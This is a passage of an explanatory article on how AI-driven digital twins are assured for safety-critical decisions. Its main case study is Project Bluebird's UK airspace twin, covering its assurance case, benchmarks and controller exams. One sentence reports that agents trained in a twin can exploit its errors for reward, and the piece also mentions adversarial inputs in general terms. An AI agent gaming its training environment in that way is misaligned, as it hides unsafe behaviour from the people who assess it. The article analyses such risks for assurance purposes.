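# Assurance of AI-driven digital twins in safety-critical decisions

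## What a digital twin is and what assuring one means

A digital twin is a computer model of one particular real thing, such as an aircraft, a patient or a power grid. It takes in data from that thing, called its physical counterpart, predicts how the counterpart will behave and informs decisions about it. The US Air Force Research Laboratory has worked on twins of individual airframes so that crews can schedule each aircraft's maintenance according to its own condition, and medical researchers have built twins of hearts and of the metabolism of people with diabetes. A wrong prediction about an aircraft or a patient can injure someone, and one about a power grid or a water network can cut off an essential service. Assuring a twin means gathering evidence that would justify relying on it for a given decision, and presenting that evidence so that other people can check it.

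The idea of a digital twin is older than the term. Wagg, Burr and colleagues (2025) repeat the usual account in *The philosophical foundations of digital twinning*. It begins with the physical duplicates that NASA's mission control used during the Apollo programme to help astronauts when their oxygen tanks failed. In the early 2000s, Michael Grieves, writing on how manufacturers manage a product over its life, described a virtual counterpart linked to the product. The term "digital twin" emerged at NASA around 2010.

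Digital twins have many definitions, but much of the recent research literature has adopted the one the US National Academies gave in *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024). It defines a twin as a set of virtual constructs that mimics the structure, context and behaviour of a natural, engineered or social system. Data from the physical counterpart keep the constructs up to date, the constructs can predict beyond the existing data, and the predictions inform decisions that have some value. The committee added a separate sentence to make the two-way interaction between the virtual and the physical central to the definition.

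A digital twin differs from an ordinary simulation because it is linked to one particular physical object. An engineer can simulate how a crack grows in a wing panel from assumed loads and handbook material properties, but the result describes a typical aircraft of that type. The simulation becomes part of a twin when measurements from one aircraft keep updating it and someone uses the updated prediction to decide when that aircraft flies. A one-way data display, which researchers call a digital shadow, shows measurements from the aircraft, but nothing comes back to change what happens to the aircraft.

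There is less agreement on how the return path from the model to the real system must work. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a scheme in which data flows automatically in both directions, whereas the National Academies also accept a loop that a person closes by reading the prediction and acting on it. The difference matters for safety because a person can refuse bad advice if they recognise it as bad. The paper also cites an earlier review in which fewer than 10% of digital twin studies demonstrated any feedback from the model to the real system, so much of what is called a digital twin would meet neither definition.

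The British government's definition, written by the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, is stricter. *Digital Twin (official)* (2025) requires a twin to match its counterpart to a known tolerance and without statistical bias, and to come with a stated range of validity and a list of assumptions. The physical system must also remain safe if the connection to the twin fails. Because this definition includes part of the assurance, an untested model would not qualify as a twin.

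### Where machine learning enters

Some twins contain no machine learning. A mechanistic twin computes its predictions from equations of physics, chemistry or physiology, with parameters that its developers fit to the counterpart. Developers can add machine learning to such a twin at several points, and it introduces a different kind of error at each.

Developers usually build a surrogate, a fast learned substitute for a physics model, for speed. They run the slow model in advance on many combinations of inputs, train a neural network or a statistical model to reproduce the outputs, and install the trained model in the twin, where it can answer within the time the decision allows. The surrogate inherits the physics model's errors and adds its own, which tend to be worst for inputs unlike those in the training runs. Chen and colleagues object that researchers commonly benchmark surrogates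 on offline predictive accuracy rather than on their contribution to the downstream decision. A surrogate with a low average error can still mislead an engineer if its errors cluster around the crack length at which a panel needs repair.

A learned correction leaves the physics model in place and adds a term to it:

prediction = physics model(inputs) + learned correction(inputs)

*Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) describes these as "delta" models and gives the example of a hybrid that forecast a standard equation of chaotic behaviour further ahead than the incomplete physics model could alone. In *Bridging Data and Physics* (2025), the correction comes from a graph neural network, which computes over points and the connections between them. The developers trained it only on the effects that a linear physics model leaves out. Keeping the correction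 separate also helps with assurance, because an engineer can monitor its size and treat it as a warning if it becomes comparable to the physics term. However, this arrangement offers no guarantee in conditions that the correction's training data never covered.

Machine learning can also estimate the real system's current state from raw images, sensor streams and records, and it can make the decision itself. An AI agent may act directly on the twin's predictions, or train inside the twin before working on the real system. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes a twin in which developers train and evaluate AI agents for air traffic control. An agent trained this way can come to rely on the twin's errors, because a manoeuvre that works only in the twin earns the same reward as one that would also work in real airspace.

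### One update, worked by hand

With or without machine learning, a twin needs a step that combines the model's prediction with the latest sensor measurement. Suppose a model predicts that a crack is 10 mm long, with a standard deviation of 2 mm, and a sensor then measures 12 mm, with a standard deviation of 1 mm. The standard rule weights each number by the inverse of its variance (the standard deviation squared), so the more precise number gets more weight.

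Weight of the model: 1/2² = 0.25

Weight of the sensor: 1/1² = 1

Combined estimate: (0.25 × 10 + 1 × 12) / 1.25 = 11.6 mm

Combined standard deviation: √(1/1.25) ≈ 0.9 mm

The estimate is closer to the sensor reading, and its uncertainty is smaller than that of either source alone, which makes updating worthwhile. But the rule assumes that the two errors are independent and that each averages out to zero. The formula for the standard deviation also does not include the reading, so the twin would become just as confident if the sensor read 20 mm.

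Now suppose the crack is 14 mm long and does not grow between readings, but the sensor always reads 2 mm short, so every reading is 12 mm. The panel needs repair once the crack reaches 13 mm.

| Readings used | Estimate | Standard deviation | Computed chance that the crack exceeds 13 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 mm | 2.0 mm | 7% |
| One | 11.6 mm | 0.9 mm | 6% |
| Ten | 12.0 mm | 0.3 mm | 0.04% |
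| Ten, allowing for a shared sensor error of 2 mm | 11.0 mm | 1.4 mm | 8% |

After ten readings, the twin calculates the chance that the crack is past the repair limit as about one in 2,500, although the crack has been past that limit all along. A routine check on incoming data would not catch the error, because the first reading differs from the prediction by 2 mm and the stated uncertainties imply a typical difference of √(4 + 1) ≈ 2.2 mm. Later readings agree with the twin even better, because its estimate has moved towards the sensor's readings. The last row of the table shows the result if the developers allow for the possibility that all the readings share an offset, with a standard deviation of 2 mm. The estimate is still wrong, but its uncertainty never falls below about 1.4 mm, however many readings arrive, so an engineer would still see a reason to inspect.

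*Validating medical digital twins for clinical decision support* (Vallée, 2026) describes the same failure in digital twins of patients. If the assumed relation between the body and the measurements is wrong, a twin's estimates can stay consistent and report low uncertainty while drifting away from the patient's true state. Delayed observations, missing data and a disease that changes in ways the model omits can all start the drift. Vallée warns that ordinary accuracy scores may miss it, because short-term forecasts can remain good under the treatment and measurement practices that produced the data. Vallée proposes testing the updating step directly, for instance by varying how often measurements arrive and checking whether the stated uncertainties stay accurate over time.

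### Verification, validation and the assurance case

Engineers divide the checking of a model into three tasks, which the National Academies define using a 2012 report by the US National Research Council. Verification checks whether the software correctly implements and solves the intended model. It would catch a programming error that swapped the two weights in the crack example and made the twin report 10.4 mm instead of 11.6 mm. The twin with the biased sensor would pass verification because its arithmetic is correct.

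Validation means checking whether the model matches the real world well enough for the decision the twin is meant to support. For the crack, someone would have to measure the panel by a separate method and compare the results. A twin that is often off by 2 mm may be good enough to rank a fleet for inspection but not to clear one aircraft to fly without inspection. The choice of score also depends on the decision, since the average error may be suitable for ranking, but clearance requires looking at the worst error.

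Uncertainty quantification means estimating how wrong a prediction may be and where the error may come from. The definition sets the goal of accounting for all sources of uncertainty. The entry in the third row of the table fails to do this, and the entry in the fourth does better.

Vallée's central principle is that the validation required of a twin should match the claim made about it. Good forecasts and well-calibrated uncertainty estimates may be enough for a twin that only monitors a patient. A twin that compares treatments also needs interventional correctness, meaning that it gives the right distribution of outcomes for each action doctors could take.

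Every validation result holds only within an operational domain, the range of conditions in which people intend to rely on the twin's predictions. The British definition gives the example of a twin trained on data from a known temperature range, and calls for immediate reassessment if the real object has to operate outside the validated range. Engineers can often do most of the validation for a conventional simulation before use, but the National Academies conclude that validation of a twin has to be continual. Technicians replace sensors, the physical counterpart ages, developers revise the model, and managers use it to answer new questions. Any of these changes can invalidate evidence that was sound when it was collected.

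An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated use. For the crack twin, the top claim might be that its estimates are accurate enough to set inspection dates for one aircraft type in normal service. Narrower claims about the code, the sensors, the range of loads and the procedure for changing the model would support it, each backed by a test result or a record. Writing the argument down exposes gaps. For example, a reviewer could ask for the calibration data needed to support a claim that the sensors have no common offset. The developers of the UK airspace twin used an assurance case because, as *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* reports, the standards in their field still centred on deterministic methods and gave too little guidance for a probabilistic twin with machine learning in it.

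### Explainability, robustness and accountability

An accurate prediction can still be unsafe to act on. The people who use it may be unable to tell why the twin made it, the twin may fail when its data are faulty, or there may be nobody accountable for the result. Each of these problems needs a separate requirement.

Explainability means that people can find out why a twin produced a given output. There are several kinds of explanation. Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to the output. For a learned model of crack growth, it might give most of the weight to flight hours. That weighting describes the model, and it would hold even if the model had learned something false or flight hours were only a proxy for the number of heavy landings. A physically grounded explanation uses laws and quantities that can be checked on the physical counterpart, for example that repeated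 loads of a certain size are raising the stress at the crack's tip. An engineer can check for those loads with a strain gauge.

Causal explanations concern what would happen if someone acted differently. Vallée uses treatment records to illustrate the difficulty of providing them. Doctors give aggressive treatment to the sickest patients, so a twin trained on the records may represent the treatment as making outcomes worse. Severity of illness affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome, so it is an unmeasured confounder if the records omit it. The twin has learned E[Y | A = a], the average outcome Y among patients who received treatment a, but the doctor needs E[Y | do(A = a)], the average outcome if someone assigned that treatment. A feature attribution computed on this twin would accurately show that treatment intensity predicts death, and a doctor who read it as a reason to withhold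 treatment could do harm. *Healthcare Digital Twins Across Scales* (Azamfirei, Bica and colleagues, 2026) notes that authors who present a twin as a guide to treatment seldom state the causal assumptions on which it depends.

Robustness is the ability to keep giving safe and usable outputs when conditions turn bad. The ordinary threats are faults, such as a sensor that drops out, sticks or drifts, and distribution shift, in which changed conditions make the data in use differ from the data used to build the model. Attackers can also use adversarial inputs, which are data altered to make a model give a wrong output. The National Academies point out that a twin's close connection to its physical counterpart opens several routes for attack. An attacker could tamper with the physical system while feeding the twin false data, or impersonate the twin and send the system harmful commands. Someone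 with access to an aircraft's twin could also experiment on it to find weaknesses that the aircraft's operator does not know about.

Feedback is a subtler threat because it can arise without a fault or an attacker. A twin's advice changes what happens to its counterpart, and therefore the data the twin receives next. If the crack twin underestimates a crack, the maintenance crew will inspect that panel less often and skip inspections that might have corrected the error. Azamfirei and colleagues list this kind of instability among the plausible failures of healthcare twins, along with automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendations too readily. Automation bias weakens the common argument that a person in the loop makes a twin safe.

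Accountability means that identifiable people or organisations answer for a decision that a twin informed. In practice, it requires an audit record of the data, model versions, outputs and human decisions, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. This is harder for a twin than for a fixed program because the model that gave last month's advice may no longer exist unless someone kept it. *SEAL-DT* (2026), a framework for assuring the security of twins, would have developers document what a twin can and cannot observe, which actions it may support and which of its claims have evidence behind them. It also forbids treating facts known only to the simulator as the twin's observations, an easy shortcut in simulated tests. Such records can show who knew what but do not settle who is liable, and the National Academies describe data ownership and liability for a twin as unresolved problems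 and critical barriers to wider use.

### What published studies report

Published work suggests that practice lags well behind these definitions. *A scoping review of human digital twins in healthcare applications* (Tudor, Shargo and colleagues, 2025) searched three databases in July 2024 for peer-reviewed papers in English, published since 2017, whose authors claimed to have created or evaluated a digital twin of a person or part of a person. The search returned 1,817 records, 481 of them duplicates. Two reviewers screened the rest and kept 149 studies. Only 18, or 12%, met the National Academies' definition, although that figure overstates the gap. In 17 of the 18, a person decided whether to follow the twin's recommendation. The other was a proposed implantable defibrillator that would model the patient's heart and correct its rhythm without human input. The largest group, 56 studies,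 described models that were personalised to a patient but not updated or used for a decision.

Tudor and colleagues searched the body of each of the 149 papers for the combined term "verification, validation and uncertainty quantification", usually abbreviated VVUQ, and found it in only two. This count reflects vocabulary as much as practice. About two thirds of the studies treated uncertainty or validation in some way, and a few did much of what the term describes without using it. The review's observation that many studies lacked external validation (a test on data from outside the original source) or a thorough analysis of uncertainty is better evidence of a gap. Both papers that used the term gave reasons why a rigorous treatment was not yet possible, including the lack of a clear path to regulatory approval.

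The review is also limited by having no preregistered protocol and no formal appraisal of study quality, and it acknowledges that sorting models into categories took subjective judgement. It excluded 85 papers because their full text could not be obtained. The count of 18 also makes the field look somewhat stronger than it is, since eight of those papers describe only three distinct metabolic models. Azamfirei and colleagues, who cite the review, caution that counting records with the label "digital twin" measures labelling more than capability. Their own search, which ran to July 2026, nonetheless found that external validation was uncommon across 44 publications and that prospective evaluation, in which researchers follow patients forward from the time the twin is in use, was rare. This corroborates the review only modestly, because a single author did the screening and 26 of the 44 publications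 were themselves reviews.

The aspects of trust that get the most attention vary by sector. Lam, van Moorsel and Pourmirza (2026), in *Trustworthiness in Digital Twin Systems*, reviewed existing review papers on digital twins across 13 sectors. They searched in October 2025, screened 317 papers, tagged the abstracts of the 156 that discussed trust, and read 40 in full. Governance and regulatory compliance came up most often overall, and resilience, human factors and reliability less often. Ethics and privacy led in healthcare, while cyber security came first in energy, followed by resilience and reliability, which fits a sector where a failure in one place can spread to others.

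These counts reflect what reviewers chose to put in an abstract, so they are weak evidence of which failures are common or severe. The sector groups also overlap, since Lam and colleagues place energy and transport in both the "human-centred" and the "safety-critical" groups. They conclude that aerospace and defence engineers often treat trust as implicit in rigorous engineering and compliance with regulations. That is plausible for an industry with long experience of certification, but they read only one aerospace paper in full, on energy management in drones. An abstract could omit trust because certification has dealt with it or because nobody has raised it.

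## An assurance case for the digital twin of UK airspace

Project Bluebird is a research partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the company that manages most of Britain's air traffic. More than 40 experts work on it, according to NATS's *Project Bluebird*. They have built a digital twin of the airspace that the London Area Control Centre handles. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) sets out an assurance case for the twin. It puts in writing the kind of reasoning that aerospace engineers often leave implicit.

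The twin uses radar positions, flight plans, weather data and the instructions controllers gave to pilots. The records go back to 2016 and cover more than 20 million flights, and the project also has a live feed. A user picks one or more sectors (blocks of airspace that a controller manages) to simulate, and the twin replays real traffic everywhere else. When an aircraft enters a simulated sector, an AI agent or a person takes control of it, and the twin predicts how the aircraft responds to each instruction.

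The twin is intended for training and testing AI agents for air traffic control. Nothing the twin computes goes back to real aircraft, so for now it lacks the return path that most definitions of a digital twin require. It uses machine learning in its model of aircraft performance and a large language model to invent traffic scenarios. The project uses the term "AI agent" broadly, to include some agents that follow hand-written rules.

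### How the twin predicts a descent

The twin's trajectory predictor starts from the Base of Aircraft Data (BADA), a standard performance model that the European organisation Eurocontrol maintains. BADA works from an energy balance. An aircraft whose drag exceeds its thrust loses energy, and it must give up height or speed to match. In simplified form:

rate of climb = (thrust − drag) × true airspeed / (mass × g) × other factors

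The other factors are a temperature correction and a term for how the energy divides between height and speed. Take an aircraft of 60 tonnes flying at 230 m/s, with 5 kN of thrust and 40 kN of drag, and set the other factors to 1:

(5,000 − 40,000) × 230 / (60,000 × 9.81) ≈ −13.7 m/s

The aircraft loses about 2,700 ft per minute. If its drag is 10% higher, it loses about 3,000 ft per minute. After just over three minutes, the two predictions differ by 1,000 ft, the minimum vertical separation between aircraft in this airspace.

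BADA gives a single answer for each aircraft type and starting condition, whereas real descents vary with the aircraft's weight, the airline's procedures and the pilot's timing. The Bluebird researchers therefore replace BADA's drag and airspeed in descent, and its thrust and airspeed in climb, with curves learned from past flights. For drag in descent the curve has this form:

D(h) = μ(h) + α₁φ₁(h) + α₂φ₂(h) + …

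Here μ(h) is the mean drag at altitude h. The functions φ are typical patterns of departure from that mean, which the researchers extract from the data with functional principal component analysis. The weights α set how strongly a flight follows each pattern. For each aircraft type, the researchers fit a probability distribution to the drag and airspeed weights together. Each draw from that distribution gives a plausible flight, and repeated draws show how widely flights may vary. With all the weights at zero, the predictor returns a single best estimate.

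Because the learned curves sit inside the energy equation, every generated descent respects the energy balance, which a correction added to the final output would not guarantee. However, the learned drag is not a measurement of drag, because controllers do not know an aircraft's mass. In the equation, lower mass and higher drag both make an aircraft descend faster, so radar tracks alone cannot separate the two. An explanation based on high drag would sound physical, but the same data could not confirm it.

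*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* compares the twin's best-estimate predictions with those of BADA, the industry's standard model, for Boeing 737-800s descending in the week from 1 July 2019. The average error in the rate of descent was 566 ft per minute, against 1,009 for BADA, and the average error in airspeed was 17 knots, against 23. This is a large improvement in the phase of flight that is hardest to predict. However, Keane and colleagues give the training period as July to September 2019, which includes the test week, and the published comparison does not specify whether the researchers kept that week's flights out of training. The remaining error is also nearly twice the difference that 10% of drag makes in the worked example, partly because the predictor distinguishes aircraft only by type and does not yet use an aircraft's own radar track to estimate how that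 aircraft is performing.

### How the argument is built

Keane and colleagues use a method called Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA), which comes with open-source software for building assurance cases. Safety engineers have used such cases for decades, and TEA extends them to goals such as fairness and explainability. The top-level goal claim in this case is that the twin represents the airspace and NATS's basic training course accurately and faithfully enough for its intended uses.

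Context statements then define the terms in the goal claim. Accuracy is closeness to recorded data. Fidelity is how realistically the twin represents the airspace, including whether anything relevant is missing or physically implausible. The airspace runs from 19,500 to 66,000 ft. The twin includes only a simplified version of the busier airspace below it around London's airports, and mostly excludes military and police flights. Its intended use is to answer "what if" questions while people train and test agents. Without these statements, the word "enough" in the goal claim would have no definite meaning for a reviewer to dispute.

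Below the context, the argument divides into four strategies, each of which covers one part of the system.

| Part of the system | What the team compares it with | An error the evidence should reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | The real world | The records show "descend now" where the controller said "descend when ready" |
| Virtual environment | The processed data | The software treats "speed greater than" as "speed equals" |
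| Trajectory predictor | Replayed flights | Simulated aircraft descend faster than real ones |
| AI agents | The standards for human controllers | An agent lets aircraft leave the sector at the wrong level |

This division helps the team locate faults. If a replayed flight differs from the processed data, the fault lies in the virtual environment, not the predictor. The division also makes each step of the argument depend on the earlier ones, because a predictor that matches the replay matches reality only if the replay and the data behind it are sound. The operational systems produce the "descend when ready" error by default. The team can't feasibly check the radio calls from millions of flights, so it uses radar to measure how long each pilot waited before descending and relabels the instruction accordingly.

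Each strategy breaks down into property claims, which are narrow enough to test, and each property claim rests on evidence. Keane and colleagues also record assumptions, such as that a certain error measure suits the task, and justifications, which give their reasons. A reader who accepts a test result can still reject the claim by disputing an assumption. The paper traces two claims down to their evidence, and one is much better supported than the other.

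### Scenarios from a language model

Some situations are too rare in the records to train an agent on, so the twin can generate artificial ones. The software reduces a sector to a grid with points 20 nautical miles apart and prompts a language model to place aircraft on it, specifying the duration and the numbers of aircraft, routes and interactions. An interaction is a situation in which aircraft will come too close unless a controller acts.

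The property claim is that GPT-5 generates the correct scenario for a given prompt. As evidence, the researchers ran benchmarks in which the model had to produce traffic with no interactions. They changed one quantity at a time, for example varying the number of aircraft from 2 to 30 while holding the duration, routes and route crossings fixed, and averaged the results over 10 artificial sectors. They also checked that every request had a solution, so that no failure could be due to an impossible request. The pass mark is 100%. GPT-5 came close to it unaided and reached it on every measure when it could try again after automated feedback on its errors.

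A perfect score is a demanding threshold, but the reasoning behind it is partly circular. Keane and colleagues justify it by arguing that models must and can interpret prompts correctly, and they know that models can because some already had. The loop also corrects the model with the same checks that grade it. That is a sensible way to run a generator if the checks stay on whenever anyone uses it, but the resulting score is weaker evidence about the language model on its own.

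The benchmarks also cover only what software can count. Software can't easily check, for example, whether a scenario shows one aircraft following another while a third crosses their tracks. Under the proposal, controllers would rate such results by eye, and the team would test whether rewording a prompt changes the outcome. Separate claims cover whether the scenarios resemble real traffic, which they might not even if the generator follows every instruction. Each language model needs its own set of claims, so replacing GPT-5 with a newer model would mean gathering the evidence again.

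### Generated descents against real ones

The authors examine the claim that the trajectory predictor captures the spread of real descents by Boeing 737-800s, the most common aircraft in this airspace. They use the predictor to generate many descents and compare these with real flights held out of training, using two measures of statistical distance.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For the time an aircraft takes to reach the bottom of its descent, it is 0.158, so the shares of generated and real flights that have finished descending after a given time differ by up to about 16 percentage points. The Wasserstein distance measures how far one distribution would have to move to become the other. For two groups of equal size, it is the average difference between flights paired in order from quickest to slowest. For these descent times,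 it is 31.8 seconds.

| Quantity | Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed, upper part of descent | 0.159 | 2.73 knots |
| Airspeed, lower part of descent | 0.149 | 4.49 knots |
| Rate of descent, upper part | 0.145 | 180 ft per minute |
| Rate of descent, lower part | 0.149 | 187 ft per minute |
| Time to bottom of descent | 0.158 | 31.8 seconds |

It is hard to say whether these numbers are good. With at least about 150 flights in each sample, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 0.158 is enough to reject, by the usual significance test, the hypothesis that both samples come from the same distribution. The generated descents are therefore probably distinguishable from real ones in a large sample, which is true of most models and need not matter. The two distances do not show whether an agent trained on the generated descents would learn something false,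 which is what matters. At the speed in the worked example, an aircraft covers about four nautical miles in 31.8 seconds, most of the five miles that controllers must keep between aircraft at the same level.

Keane and colleagues set no pass threshold for this claim. They explain that BADA cannot serve as a benchmark because it produces a single trajectory rather than a spread, and that a suitable threshold would depend on the aircraft type and the amount of data. For now, they check whether the distributions look alike and whether new versions of their model do better than old ones, so no specific result would count as failure. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* presents the distances as measures on which a regulator could later set limits.

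A predictor can also match the overall spread while being wrong about every individual flight. If it predicted slow descents for the aircraft that descended quickly, and fast descents for those that descended slowly, both distances would stay the same. The assurance case therefore requires a calibration test as well, in which the range predicted to contain 95% of outcomes must contain the real trajectory 95% of the time. Calibration is more relevant than the overall spread to an agent deciding whether two particular aircraft will conflict.

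### What the case leaves out

The goal claim covers only accuracy and fidelity. Keane and colleagues exclude safety, security, ethics and most of explainability because the twin is a research tool and controls no real traffic. They do not yet claim to have assured it even for research. They set out the evidence they would need and provide some of it. They write that operational use would require stricter thresholds, and that engineers would have to search for ways the system fails and examine extreme errors as well as averages.

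The authors also assume that the twin can be assured separately from the agents that use it, though they doubt this. An agent and a twin may behave together in ways that testing either alone would not reveal, and an agent trained on artificial scenarios inherits their flaws. If the twin continuously adjusted its model to live data, its developers could measure its accuracy only after the event, so they would be extrapolating from past performance when someone relied on it.

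The twin has already been used for a purpose that the published assurance case does not cover. NATS (2026) announced that in autumn 2025 it had used the twin, on a platform called BLADE, to assess applicants for controller training. A twin that is accurate enough to train software might still be a poor tool for assessing people. The relevant evidence would be whether applicants who score well go on to succeed, and NATS acknowledges that the outcomes will become clearer only after the first group has been through the college and started work. A bad hiring test is less dangerous than a bad controller, but the episode shows how easily a working model can be put to a use that its assurance case does not cover.

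The assurance case covers explainability only in part. One property claim requires agents to explain their plans. The display marks an aircraft's planned route and circles the other aircraft that influenced the decision, so that an expert can judge whether those were the relevant ones. Controllers would probably want more. For *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) observed work in two UK operations rooms and interviewed controllers. They found that controllers check a tool against other tools, learn from colleagues which unusual cases it handles badly, and draw on their understanding of how it works. Controllers are trained never to rely on tools alone.

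A learned agent would be harder to treat in this way. A case study on the TEA platform, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, considers an agent that learns by trial and error in the twin and then advises a controller who handles live traffic. Its neural network is tiny by current standards, with about 8,320 parameters, but it contains no rule that can be read as a reason for its advice. One option is to show the controller the agent's running estimate of its future reward, as a sign of confidence. That reward combines safe separation with keeping to the planned route and avoiding needless instructions, so a drop in the estimate need not mean danger. The agent is still in simulation, and the case study describes the live setting as a plausible near-future scenario.

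### Measuring the case against EASA's guidance

Keane and colleagues relied heavily on a concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to decide what evidence to ask for. The UK Civil Aviation Authority, not EASA, regulates British air traffic control, but they found EASA's guidance detailed and expected the British regulator to develop its own along similar lines.

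EASA classifies AI systems by how much they take over from people. Level 1 systems assist a person, level 2 systems work in a team with a person, and level 3 systems act with little or no supervision. The assurance case places the twin at level 1, because it supplies predictions, and the agents between levels 2 and 3. EASA's concept paper addresses only levels 1 and 2, so it does not fully cover the agents that the twin was built to develop.

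EASA's guidance fits the twin itself more closely. EASA wants developers to show that their training data are complete and represent the conditions of use, and suggests dividing those conditions into cells and checking that each contains enough examples. The Bluebird team proposes to define the twin's operational domain by grouping similar flights, and to monitor live data so that the twin can warn an agent when traffic falls outside it. EASA also calls for separate training and test data, and the team holds back a fifth of its flights for testing. It further calls for an estimate of the uncertainty in each output, which the predictor supplies by sampling many trajectories. The guidance does not cover the language-model generator. Nor does it cover models that keep learning in operation, which Keane and colleagues report are incompatible with current certification. They say they aimed to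 find objectives that overlap with their own, not to satisfy a certifier.

The guidance is still changing. EASA published the second issue of the concept paper on 6 March 2024, and Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists a third issue and formal rulemaking among the agency's plans for 2024 to 2027. The Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) records that EASA published a first proposal for detailed specifications on 10 November 2025. EASA presents the proposal as a response to the requirements of the EU's AI Act and aims to create a common framework that could later extend across aviation. Unmanned Airspace reported that the consultation would last three months and that a second proposal, in 2026, would fit the framework into the rules for each branch of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, September 2026) still described the agency as moving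 towards such domain-specific requirements. The Bluebird team will probably have to redo its mapping when these requirements arrive.

### How the agents did in the controllers' exams

Accurate trajectories do not show whether an agent controls traffic well, so the project turned to the exams that NATS sets its trainees. Trainees take a five-month basic course with about 30 practice exercises on a simulator, followed by unseen exam exercises. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, spent a year adapting the course for AI agents, in 15 workshops with controllers and instructors. They kept safety, controlling, planning and coordination (handing aircraft to the next sector as agreed), and dropped radio communication and human factors.

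The exam's value depends on how accurately the twin reproduces it. The researchers fed instructions from trainees' sessions on the college simulator into the twin and compared the resulting flights. Instructors judged that errors below 500 ft vertically and 2.5 nautical miles horizontally were unlikely to create or remove a conflict. In the three exam exercises, 92% to 100% of aircraft stayed within those limits, and the team checked the rest by hand. The comparison is mostly verification, since the twin is reproducing another simulator whose code the team has.

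Each agent controlled traffic for three 30-minute runs while an instructor watched and wrote a report. A certified assessor then gave an overall grade in each area, and a pass requires a satisfactory grade in all of them. Two agents took the exam, and neither uses machine learning. Hawk follows a decision tree of rules drawn from interviews with experts. Falcon searches for efficient routes with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate plans and keeps the better ones.

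| Agent and exam date | Areas graded satisfactory | Areas graded unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

The safety failures are the most instructive result, because Falcon never let two aircraft come closer than the minimum separation. A program that counted losses of separation would have given it full marks. The assessor failed it because trainees must *ensure* separation, meaning that aircraft would stay apart without further instructions from the controller, whatever the wind or the pilots' reaction times. An agent that clears an aircraft to climb through another's level, expecting to turn one of them later, may still keep them apart every time in a short exam. The assessor described the same fault in Hawk, which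 maintained separation throughout but failed to ensure it six times and gave one unsafe instruction.

Expert judgement is also uncertain. Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently score 19 recorded sessions, some by trainees and some by agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the instructors were at least as consistent when scoring agents as when scoring trainees. This agreement is well above chance, but two instructors can still differ about one session, which is a reason for an assessor to weigh several reports together.

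In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon of NATS attributed one of the first failures to computing power. The team had cut how far ahead the agent could plan so that it could run in real time, and Cannon thought the underlying method was sound. Hawk's later improvement, however, came from changes to its logic, which its developers rewrote after reading the assessor's comments so that it would spot conflicts sooner and position aircraft earlier. Some of the gain may be specific to the exam. Carvell and colleagues describe a single set of three exam exercises, and if both rounds used it, the developers had learned something from the first report about what the second round would contain.

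The exams are also separate from the assurance of the learned predictor, which generates a spread of possible descents, because they do not use it. They run on a copy of the college's own flight model, in which an aircraft given the same instructions always flies the same path. Expert examiners have therefore assessed the agents only without the uncertainty the twin was built to represent. The published grades also do not show how a machine-learned agent would perform. The TEA case study describes its learning agent as having qualified through these exams, but later asks whether such an agent should take them, and Carvell and colleagues report no exam result for one.

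### The live shadow trial

The project's main goal for 2026 was a shadow trial on live traffic, which Karp and Iannotta described in the magazine *Aerospace America*. Live data would leave the operations room through a one-way link, an agent would send instructions to the digital copies of the aircraft, and the researchers would compare the agent's performance with that of the controllers on duty. In preparatory trials on recorded traffic, an agent controlled the sector between 20,000 and 30,000 ft over London while human controllers worked the sector above. The Turing Institute called the results promising, and the controllers pointed out places where the twin was unrealistic.

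As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report that the live trial took place, so there are no results to assess. In January, Keane and colleagues still listed the trial as an aim. The live feed had just become available, and the software to use it was in development. A NATS update in the spring on the project's awards did not mention a completed trial. In November, Procter and Rouncefield, whose work the project funded, wrote that the details of how agents might enter air traffic control remained unspecified. Silicon UK's *UK Researchers Develop Train AI To Aid Air-Traffic Controllers* had reported that the project would end in 2026. The trial may have been delayed, or the team may have run it and not yet published the results.

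The trial would test whether the twin and the agent can cope with late, missing or noisy data at the speed of real operations, which no replay can fully test. But even a successful trial would leave part of the question open, because once the agent gives an instruction that the human controller did not, the digital aircraft no longer follows the real one. The trajectory predictor then determines the consequences of the agent's decision, while aircraft in neighbouring sectors continue to behave as they did in response to the human. The comparison would therefore depend on the claim for which the assurance case has not yet set a pass mark.

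## Testing an intensive-care simulator against patient records

Doctors can ask a digital twin how a patient would have responded to a different treatment, but hospital records contain only the outcome of the treatment the patient received. A developer can therefore show that a twin reproduces thousands of recorded patients without knowing whether it predicts what would happen if a doctor changed the treatment. Radar records have the same gap when an AI agent turns an aircraft that the human controller left alone, because they don't include the path that follows.

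In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (2026, first posted in 2023), Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues work out what records can and cannot establish about a digital twin. They then test the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body, against the records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, in which an infection leads to organ failure. Pulse contains no machine learning, though researchers use its output to train machine-learning models, as Nanini, Wiedemann and colleagues (2026) note in *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes*. It represents the heart, lungs, kidneys and other systems as a network resembling an electrical circuit, and solves the resulting equations 50 times per simulated second. In this test, Pulse was not a full digital twin, because it started from a patient's data but took in no later measurements.

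### What the twin has to get right

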